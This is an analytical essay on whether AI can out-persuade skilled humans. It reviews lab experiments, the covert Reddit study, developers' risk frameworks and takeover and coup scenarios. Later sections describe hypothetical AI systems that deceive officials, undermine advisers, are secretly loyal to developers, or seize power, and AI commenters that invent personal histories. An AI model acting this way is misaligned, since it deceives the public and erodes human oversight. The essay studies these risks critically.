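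But 275 people are too few to establish the human maximum. They included 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament, roughly the top tenth of a sample that resembled the UK population. Under the researchers' model, a new member of that group has a 0.09% chance of being more persuasive than AI. The top tenth of British adults is more than 5 million people, so that rate implies about 5,000 who are more persuasive than AI. The true number could be zero or much larger, because the estimate extrapolates from 87 people and assumes that their skill follows a bell curve. It would be larger if persuasive talent has the long tail that the AI Futures Project describes.

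OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's original plan for tracking catastrophic risks, set the hardest standard. A model would have reached the "critical" level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. AI is a long way from that. Among participants in the 2026 experiments who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. AI did much better than humans, but it still failed to persuade about half of these participants, on questions where changing their minds required no sacrifice.

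### What laboratory experiments leave out

The people AI tried to persuade in those experiments were paid about £12 an hour. They could leave after two exchanges, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone who gets an unexpected message about the state pension age isn't paid to read it. If only 5% of the people a campaign contacted stayed to talk, a 13-point effect on those who talked would average 0.65 points across everyone contacted. A street fundraiser first has to get people to stop, but the experiments recruited participants for both the human and AI persuaders. Canvassers may be better than AI at getting people to stop.

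Relying on self-reported attitudes is another weakness. A participant who has just heard 14 minutes of arguments for keeping the monarchy can guess which answer the researchers might like, unlike someone in the control group who chatted about a neutral subject. This could inflate the measured effects of both AI and human persuaders.

The follow-up survey in September 2026 helps to check for this. Among the people who answered again, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers argue that politeness or inattention can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a reasonable argument that the 1.9 points were a real effect, but the other 11 could have been real changes of mind that wore off or answers that people never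 quite believed.

Most people seldom think about the pension age, so their opinions on it may be unusually easy to shift. The evidence on this is mixed. AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). But it was also larger among people who initially disagreed, who also had more room to move.

Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* (2025) describes a 2024 study in *Science* that tested whether AI could change beliefs people already held. More than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory explained their evidence to an AI, which then responded to it. One man was certain that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job because jet fuel can't melt steel. The AI explained that burning jet fuel is hot enough to halve the strength of steel beams. The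 conversations durably reduced belief in the theories, so AI can change people's minds about subjects that matter to them. But the AI was arguing for the truth, and the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing.

Typing probably handicaps human persuaders, as the experiment that slowed the AI down suggests. Recent large experiments cited by the 2026 researchers give less support to the common assumption that meeting face to face would also help humans by building rapport. In political messaging, video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and careful, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. If those findings hold more widely, speech would help human persuaders mainly by letting them deliver facts faster.

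Participants may also suspect that they are talking to a machine. In the 2025 debates between GPT-4 and ordinary people, participants correctly identified an AI opponent about three times in four, according to Reason. Those who thought they were debating an AI agreed with their opponent more, and the researchers speculated that this was because losing to a machine hurts less. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the causation could run the other way, with people guessing that an unusually good argument came from a machine.

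The 2026 researchers didn't ask participants to guess which kind of persuader they had, because most took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. They note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive in experiments so far. Outside experiments, however, someone who finds out that a "bank employee" is a program may stop replying, which a paid participant is less free to do.

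### The Reddit experiment

The covert Reddit experiment that Linch describes avoided several of these problems. On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there between November 2024 and March 2025. The posters weren't paid to read them, had chosen the topics themselves, and didn't know they were in an experiment. For some comments, the AI tailored its argument to traits such as the poster's age, gender and politics, which another model had inferred from past posts. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

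The researchers got these realistic conditions by deceiving the forum's users. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers didn't ask the moderators or users for permission. In April 2025 the moderators made the experiment public and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

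The result would be hard to interpret even if everyone had consented. Many human comments on the forum are a few lines typed in a spare minute, so the AI was competing mostly against casual effort. The AI also invented personal histories, and a human who was equally willing to pose as a rape victim might have earned more deltas too. People lose nothing by giving a delta, and they post on the forum because they are open to changing their minds. If the experiment were repeated now, some of the "human" comments would come from AI, which writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums.

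OpenAI used old posts from the same forum for a test that deceived nobody. Models wrote replies in private, and contractors rated how persuasive they were compared with human replies. But the contractors hadn't posted the opinions themselves, so their ratings measured how persuasive an argument looked to an onlooker and couldn't show whether it would have changed the poster's mind.

### Acting against one's own interest

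Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", a phrase they don't define. People sometimes harm themselves knowingly, as when a cult member gives away his house. More often, someone misleads them about their interests, as when a pensioner sends her savings to a fake bank. A reasonable definition should include both, since fraud is one of people's main fears about persuasive AI.

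A donation is a doubtful case. Someone who gives 60p of an unexpected £1 to Save the Children has less money but may be glad she gave it. A better test is whether she would still approve of the decision later, knowing everything the persuader knew. The 2026 researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months after the first. Those who had talked with AI or a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group. This doesn't mean the original donors regretted their gifts, because an appeal can wear off.

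It is even harder to tell whether a changed vote goes against the voter's own interests. Experiments have found that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences, but one vote almost never decides an election, so voting differently does the voter almost no harm. People also disagree about which party would serve a given voter best, so a researcher who counted a switch between parties as an act against self-interest would be taking sides in the election.

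A payment to a scammer clearly qualifies. But AI could be much better than human scammers and still fail to persuade most people. Suppose that a skilled human scammer succeeds with 1 in 1,000 of the people he contacts and an AI system with 2 in 1,000. That would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, even though the AI would be nowhere near OpenAI's "critical" level.

The quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes closest to testing the clause, because quiz takers who believed a false argument lost money, much as fraud victims do. Claude beat the paid human persuaders there too, but they had no particular training and the sums were small, so the result doesn't contradict the prediction.

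Listeners also seemed poor at noticing false claims in the 2026 experiments. They were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of the persuader's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). People might check more carefully when more is at stake, such as when a stranger asks for their savings.

An ethical test could build on the fake phishing messages that many companies already send to their staff. A company could randomly assign each employee to a professional security tester or an AI system, and the tester or AI would try, by phone or chat, to get a password that opened nothing. Employees would know in advance that such tests happen, and the researchers would explain everything afterwards. Employees who gave up the password would be breaking a rule they had good reason to keep. If the human testers succeeded with 5% of employees and AI with 8%, researchers would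 need about 1,050 employees in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which is feasible at a large company.

Researchers could also give volunteers £50, warn them that someone might try to trick them out of it during the next month, and refund any losses at the end. The warning would make volunteers more careful than most fraud victims, so the test would probably understate how persuasive both AI and human tricksters were, but it would still allow a fair comparison between them.

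### How developers and institutes test for manipulation

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act autonomously. The company stopped tracking persuasion on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to cause with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

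OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria but didn't say which ones it failed. Propaganda and fraud were common long before 2021, and opinions can change back, as the follow-up survey suggests. An election result is much harder to reverse, however, so OpenAI's position is weaker for political persuasion than for most other kinds.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore stop assessing models for persuasion risk before releasing them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer on the list of risks OpenAI wanted to research further, and thought that including it had been one of the best features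 of the original framework. One item on that list, "long-range autonomy", does mention a form of persuasion. It covers the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including tricking people when the plan requires it.

OpenAI has since returned manipulation to at least one of its lists of risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has a risk tier for "harmful manipulation", alongside tiers for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks, so OpenAI probably added the tier in response to regulation.

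Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. This is a more practical standard than "superhuman", because a model no more persuasive than a good con artist could still meet it by talking to enough people.

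The most rigorous public tests, the 2026 experiments that the UK AI Security Institute helped run, measured how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade. They do not show whether a chatbot manipulates its users without such an instruction.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can learn anything about safety from laboratory tests of persuasion, because the tests are so far removed from real situations. They note that *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* itself stresses that its study was not a "social science experiment".

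### The persuasion half of the prediction so far

Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have commented publicly on the 2026 results. The persuasion half of their prediction still stands as worded, because nobody has compared AI with skilled humans at getting people to do something that would seriously harm their own interests. But it is less convincing than the forecasting half, because AI has at best matched trained people at forecasting, while at full speed it has beaten every group of trained people it has faced at persuasion.

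The prediction therefore depends on listeners becoming so much harder to persuade when they have something to lose that AI's advantage disappears. That is plausible when people could lose their life savings, but the quiz experiment is mild evidence against it, because Claude kept its lead over paid human persuaders when quiz takers had a little money at stake.

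## Persuasion through scale, repetition and relationships

Even if a single conversation can change a person's mind only so much, many conversations could still shift opinion across a country. No campaign can afford to give every voter a personal canvasser for a year, but a company with enough computers could provide an AI one. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI systems with personal ties to their users could persuade millions of people directly, without waiting for some of them to persuade others, and so change mass opinion quickly. If so, AI could have far more influence than any human persuader, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it will never be much better than humans at persuading one person.

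### What it costs to reach a voter

Voters have to pay attention to a message before they can accept it, and laboratory experiments skip the first step. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran two experiments with 10,417 people, in which a conversation with Claude changed opinions on policy issues such as immigration about as much as a campaign video did. They then estimated what it would cost to get people to watch a video or talk to the chatbot.

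The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk with the chatbot, and 55 people did, at $3.63 per conversation plus about 5 cents to run the model. In their first experiment, one conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. If conversations outside the experiment worked equally well, each lasting convert would cost about $74. Offering people $1 to talk reduced the estimate to $53, and recruiting them from Prolific, a website for paid surveys, reduced it to $48. The estimate for the campaign video was $100.

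These assumptions favour the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside the experiment, where viewers can look away. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per convert, far less than the chatbot under any of the three methods.

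Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On immigration, four of them raised support by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the cost per convert would fall from $74 to about $50.

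Almost all of the chatbot's cost comes from getting people to talk to it. Ordinary human persuaders in the 2026 experiments were paid £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation, and AI reduces that to a few pence. But someone still has to find people who want to talk, and of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

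Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections also texted many voters, but few replied. KPBS's *The new robocall* (2024) reports that texting San Diego's likely voters costs $15,000 to $20,000, about a tenth of the price of a mailing. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a human almost always writes the first message and AI takes over when a voter replies. Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts that led to about 400 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

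*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that in an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, about 1 in 25 American voters said a chatbot had persuaded them to support its candidate. At that rate, those 400 conversations would win about 16 voters. At 3 cents a text, each voter won would cost about $43, before the software company's fee. Many campaigns could afford that but would soon run out of people willing to talk.

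### Why campaigns change so few votes

Ordinary campaigning barely changes how Americans vote in general elections. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments by other researchers with nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. One of the rare exceptions was when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded. Most AI experiments also measure opinions immediately, so they may be a poor guide to how people vote.

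These experiments measured the effect of one more contact on people who had already heard a lot from both sides, so an average of zero doesn't mean that political messages have no influence. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that a single advertisement is a tiny share of the political communication a person encounters in her lifetime. Each advertisement could have a very small effect even if such communication had formed nearly all of her political views.

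Rival messages also offset one another. In the *Nature* experiment, chatbots supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and chatbots supporting Trump moved her supporters 2.3 points towards him, according to CBS News. If equal numbers of each candidate's supporters had talked to the rival's chatbot, the average shift would have been less than 1 point towards Harris. Rival campaigns cancel each other out only if they have similar systems and reach similar numbers of people.

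People may also resist a message because of who sends it. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are better at rejecting those that conflict with their loyalties. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who were well disposed towards scientific authority became more likely to support climate action, and those who weren't became less likely to.

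There is less evidence that people discount a message because it comes from a machine. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot that claimed to be human and others to one that said it was an AI. The two were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. Participants in the *Nature* experiment knew they were talking to AI, and some still moved towards a candidate they had opposed. Knowing who a chatbot works for may therefore protect people more than knowing that it is an AI.

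### How long one conversation lasts

Follow-up surveys differ a good deal on how quickly the effects of AI conversations fade. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand ran the 2024 study in which an AI answered people's evidence for conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Opinions about policies faded faster:

| Subject of the conversation | Time before the follow-up | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
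|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Two months | Nearly all |
| Immigration (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | Five weeks | 57% |
| British political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | One month | 36% to 42% |
| British policies (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) | Five to ten months | 14% |

The rows come from different people and questions, so they don't form a single curve. Conspiracy theories may be different because the AI corrected a factual belief by responding to the reasons each person had given for it. An opinion about the pension age is easier to change and probably easier to change back. Lasting effects were not unique to AI, since the campaign video about immigration kept 56% of its effect after five weeks.

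An effect that fades within months can still matter if the conversation happens just before an election or referendum. For anyone who wants to change opinions permanently, it matters more whether further conversations add to the effect of the first.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

Suppose that a conversation moves a woman 10 points towards a policy and that 4 of those points remain after a month. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 80% of it remains after a week. Now suppose that she has the same kind of conversation every week. If each one adds a full 10 points, her opinion will keep moving until the weekly gain equals the weekly loss, which happens at

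10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points.

If each conversation only restores the effect that has faded since the last one, she will stay at about 10 points for as long as the conversations continue. So the total effect differs fivefold between these two assumptions, although the first conversation has the same effect in both.

The steady rate of decay would leave about 0.01% of the effect after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found about 14%, so part of the effect seems to last much longer than the rest. If the lasting parts from each conversation added up, even one conversation every few months could slowly change someone's opinion.

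Evidence on repetition is thin and mixed. In the 2025 quiz experiment, Claude's advantage over paid human persuaders shrank during the quiz, which suggests that people become warier or get used to a persuader's style. By contrast, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed news claims with an AI over a month and found that the share of their conversation in which they agreed with it rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Their independent thinking, as the researchers measured it, stayed at around 7%. But agreeing with an AI that is correcting misinformation is often sensible, and agreement during a conversation may not last.

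In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) assigned Italian adults to one of four AI models and had each person discuss the same subject with the same model once a week for four weeks. After every session, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. The study had no comparison group that went without the conversations, so it can't separate the models' influence from other causes of change. A persuader who depends on repetition also has to keep people coming back, and only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions.

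Researchers have long studied repeated exposure to partisan news. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that academics and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan news fade quickly after one exposure but accumulate over many. The Harvard study suggests that accumulation depends on the audience, since repetition made the climate messages more tiring for people who distrusted the source. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists the effect of repeated conversations with AI as an open question.

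### Attachment to an AI system

People might keep coming back to a chatbot because they like it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of this. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama, a freely available model from Meta, and asked them to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations so that the versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. The warm versions joked, showed emotion and talked about themselves.

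The table gives the difference between the warm and the cold versions on 100-point scales.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 |

Reliance is the measure closest to persuasion, because it covers acting on the AI's advice and using its information. Warmth increased reliance only slightly, and the effect was barely significant (p = 0.042). The conversation topic had a larger effect. Participants assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

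The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and people resisted the warmest one. The warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, although sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they increasingly wanted the AI while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. A month of warm conversation brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health.

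One result does look like persuasion by repetition. After four weeks, people who had talked with the warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined than the others to believe that AI systems are really conscious. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. This suggests that a month of friendly contact can change a belief that one conversation does not, though the comparison is imperfect because the team didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

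Whether attached users are easier to persuade is less clear. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people faced a fictional problem that they knew nothing about, and an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded, but neither a warm manner nor advice tailored to their situation persuaded people by increasing their trust. Participants tended to side with the assistant over the expert even without tailoring. People may defer to an assistant because it seems competent, even if they feel no friendship toward it.

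Human persuaders also have relationships with their listeners, often much older than any the listeners have with an AI. The AI in the 2026 experiments competed against strangers. A text from a friend can be unusually effective, and the 2026 team acknowledges that AI's lead may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. A daughter who has warned her father about a scam may have more influence on him than a chatbot he has used for a month.

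### When one assistant advises most people

People already bring their questions to general assistants, while campaign chatbots have to attract an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT and five rivals had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If most people relied on one company's assistant for advice, several of the obstacles above would weaken at the same time.

The company wouldn't have to buy attention, which is the main cost in the estimates above. It could repeat a message whenever the subject came up. Rival messages would offset it less, because many users would hear about the other side through the same assistant. Users would also have less reason to be on guard, since an assistant that helps with their tax returns doesn't seem like a campaign worker. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of zero in competitive elections, so their result may not apply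 here.

Chat assistants can already influence what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told a chat assistant to promote sponsored products, and 61% of participants chose one, compared with about 22% when the products appeared in search results. Warning participants and labelling the products as sponsored reduced the share only to 55%. When the researchers told the assistant to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 41%. Participants valued what they had chosen at least as much as people whom nobody had tried to persuade, and satisfied customers have little reason to complain or switch to another assistant. But choosing a product is a smaller step than abandoning a political party.

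A small effect on voters could decide a close election. If 60% of voters used the same assistant and it persuaded 1 in 50 of them to switch from one of two candidates to the other, 1.2% of all voters would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 2.4 points. Trump won the national popular vote in 2024 by about 1.5 points. Nobody has shown that an assistant could do this outside an experiment, but 1 in 50 is half the rate that the *Nature* experiment measured among Americans straight after a conversation.

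Whoever controlled the assistant would have this influence, either the company or, as Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper, someone who had taken over the system. Some chatbots already lean towards their owners' opinions. Myers and Rosenbluth give the example of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. At present, the main protection against this kind of influence is that people who dislike Grok can easily use something else.

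Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this argument without giving up their prediction, because the argument doesn't require AI to persuade better than a trained human. The danger comes from one company standing between people and their information, and they already argue in their essay that AI's effects depend on power, not intelligence. They would probably treat a dominant assistant much as regulators treat a dominant search engine or broadcaster, with competition law, disclosure rules and outside audits.

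Researchers could catch crude bias by opening hundreds of accounts, asking the assistant the same questions about both candidates and comparing the answers. They would find it much harder to detect bias that appeared only in private conversations with users who had talked to the assistant for months.

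## How far takeover and power-concentration scenarios depend on superhuman persuasion

If a dominant assistant tilted an election, voters could still remove the winner at the next one. In other scenarios, AI systems or the few people who control them gain power that nobody can take back. Many of these scenarios involve an AI that can talk people into almost anything. We can test how much they depend on that ability by assuming that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling, so that no AI ever persuades or forecasts better than the best human teams. Superhuman persuasion is essential if a scenario would fail without it, helpful if the scenario would become slower or less likely, and irrelevant if nothing would change.

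### Bostrom's six superpowers

In the chapter on cognitive superpowers in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that could help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning (including forecasting), social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. The main uses he gives for social manipulation are recruiting human helpers, persuading the gatekeepers of an isolated AI to connect it to the outside world, and persuading governments and organizations to adopt a policy.

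A ceiling at the human level would remove social manipulation from Bostrom's list of superpowers and weaken strategic planning. It would also contradict his argument that a system good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire any other superpower it lacked. If people are already near the limit in persuasion, extra intelligence wouldn't help much there.

Superhuman persuasion would help the AI in Bostrom's scenario but is not essential, because most of the scenario would still be possible with the other four abilities. The AI first prepares in secret, when it could hack instead of persuade, and later acts openly, using technology it has invented. The gatekeepers also matter less than they did in 2014, because companies now connect AI systems to the internet themselves.

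### Carlsmith's broader argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) relies less on any particular skill. It considers AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring great power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. By this definition, a system that was only as persuasive as a human but far better at research and engineering would still be dangerous, though persuasion would help it too.

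Carlsmith divided his argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true. Multiplied together, they give about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. A ceiling on persuasion would mainly affect the fifth step, that AI systems seeking power would end up disempowering nearly all of humanity, which he put at 40%. If the ceiling halved that probability and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 5% to about 2.6%, which would probably still worry anyone who took the original estimate seriously.

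### AI 2027 and the trusted adviser

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe a takeover in much more detail in *AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, that do more and more of its research. In the darker of the story's two endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

The endings diverge in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Some researchers want to stop using it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to continue, so two members voting the other way would have stopped the use of Agent-4. Humans make the winning argument, and superhuman persuasion plays no part in the story's most important decision.

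The scenario doesn't depend on mass persuasion either. In July, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. By November, most support negotiating with China, which wants both countries to pause, but the President sides with OpenBrain.

Agent-5 then becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It is better at company politics than any group of humans, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim it could convince anyone of anything, because they aren't sure even a superintelligence could. They say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics "as a typical corporate lobbyist".

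This is convincing for the committee, which had already decided that things were probably fine, but less so for what follows. Real lobbyists often lose, and by then members of Congress want to stop AI and foreign leaders are demanding a pause. Agent-5 wins over most of its opponents because the economy booms and new medicines arrive every week. But suspicious people also "mellow out" after long conversations with it, and generals accept its account of China's weapons. A typical lobbyist would probably win people over like this less often.

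Small differences in persuasiveness compound when a plan needs several approvals. If an AI needed six and had an 80% chance of getting each, it would get all of them about 26% of the time. With a 95% chance of each, it would get them all about 74% of the time. Superhuman persuasion therefore helps the AIs in *AI 2027*, probably more than Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest. A ceiling on forecasting would also make Agent-5 a less valuable adviser, because part of its appeal is its ability to predict events.

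The story depends far less on superhuman persuasion than on AI that does research much better and faster than people. Agent-5 could still design medicines, weapons and robots if humans are near the ceiling only in forecasting and persuasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor believe humans are near the ceiling in most real-world mental tasks, and if they are right, nobody could build Agent-5.

### Trust without salesmanship

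An early 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes how an AI could mislead officials without being unusually eloquent. ("Misaligned" means that the AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend.) In one example, an AI falsely tells a politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. He has little reason to doubt the AI, because many of its surprising claims have been true, and because his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs after he ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill.

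The writer expects such an AI to persuade most people of something slightly crazy, though not that 1 + 1 = 3. A commenter in the discussion *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?* doubts the AI would need to be very good at persuasion, because it would have earned trust by being useful and would influence what information people saw.

No experiments support this argument, and it deliberately assumes that training has failed to make the AI trustworthy. Politicians have always had advisers with their own agendas, and they cope partly by listening to several who disagree. The danger is greatest if the staff memo, the think-tank report and the adviser's summary all come from the same AI. The post suggests using rival AI systems to catch each other's lies, making it hard for copies across the government to coordinate, and having outside researchers test for dishonesty. These precautions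 would be useful whether or not AI could persuade better than a skilled human.

### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned about people who use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, they argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials. In August 1991, for example, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days, partly because troops didn't storm the Russian parliament building. They argue that AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

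Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing in a way that ruins it. The chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems did the work of all but 20 of those people, the chance would be 82%. These figures are only an illustration, because in reality one refusal encourages others. A very persuasive AI might reduce the 1%, but replacing people would make such a refusal less likely even if the AI couldn't persuade anyone.

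The opening summary of the report describes three ways in which AI could make coups easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them.
- Developers could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence.

Persuasion plays no role in the first two cases and helps in the third. Someone has to agree to put AI systems in those positions, but they could do so just to save money or keep up with a rival country.

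Kastner wrote a scenario in which the head of an AI company rises to power gradually, through persuasion. This replaced a military coup in an earlier version, because he decided that an AI able to control robots well enough to defeat an army could probably manage something less heavy-handed. If he is right, force and persuasion can be substitutes, so a ceiling on persuasion might change how someone took power without preventing it.

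### The routes that remain

| Route to power | Example | Effect of a ceiling on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Officials in *AI 2027* talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel like losing a best friend | Small if the help is really useful |
| Economic weight | Factories in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | None once the factories exist |
| Control of institutions | AI systems loyal to one leader do the work of officials | Small, because fewer people have to agree |
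| Military strength | In *AI 2027*, the United States and China rush AI into their armed forces because each fears the other | Small if the fear already exists |
| Numbers and speed | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people | None |

The table assumes that people give AI systems these roles. Persuasion could make them do so sooner, but competition and profit already push in that direction, and some adoption has begun. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, according to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*. But letting AI command troops is a much bigger step than using it to summarize documents, and none of the scenarios shows that governments would take it.

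### What the ceiling adds to the case for human control

When Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the ceiling makes AI easier to control, they rely mainly on the general claim that AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. The claim about persuasion strengthens it. Their other reasons for confidence would survive superhuman persuasion to different degrees:

| Reason for confidence | If AI became superhuman at persuasion |
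|---|---|
| Organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous | Mostly survives, unless AI persuades them to hurry |
| Each system gets only the access it needs | Survives until someone with authority grants more |
| Audits and monitoring reveal problems | Automatic checks survive, but the people who act on them are less reliable |
| Systems must prove themselves in less important work first | Weakens, because people may trust a good record too much |
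| Regulation and competition punish unsafe companies | Survives best where the harm is easy to see |

Slow adoption is probably their most important reason, and it holds whether or not humans are near the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project replies that average use matters less than use by early adopters such as AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The survey doesn't show that AI made any important decisions, but the AI Futures Project is right about a real weakness in the argument, because even if hospitals took 20 years to adopt AI, that wouldn't stop a takeover that begins inside an AI company.

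Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it means their confidence doesn't cover military AI, which matters greatly in *AI 2027* and *AI-Enabled Coups*.

Their example of regulation and competition rewarding safety is self-driving cars. Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Waymo, which has a strong safety record, leads the market. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a harm and regulators have been slow. A persuasive AI adviser would be more like social media, because it would be hard to prove that its bad advice about a treaty caused a harm.

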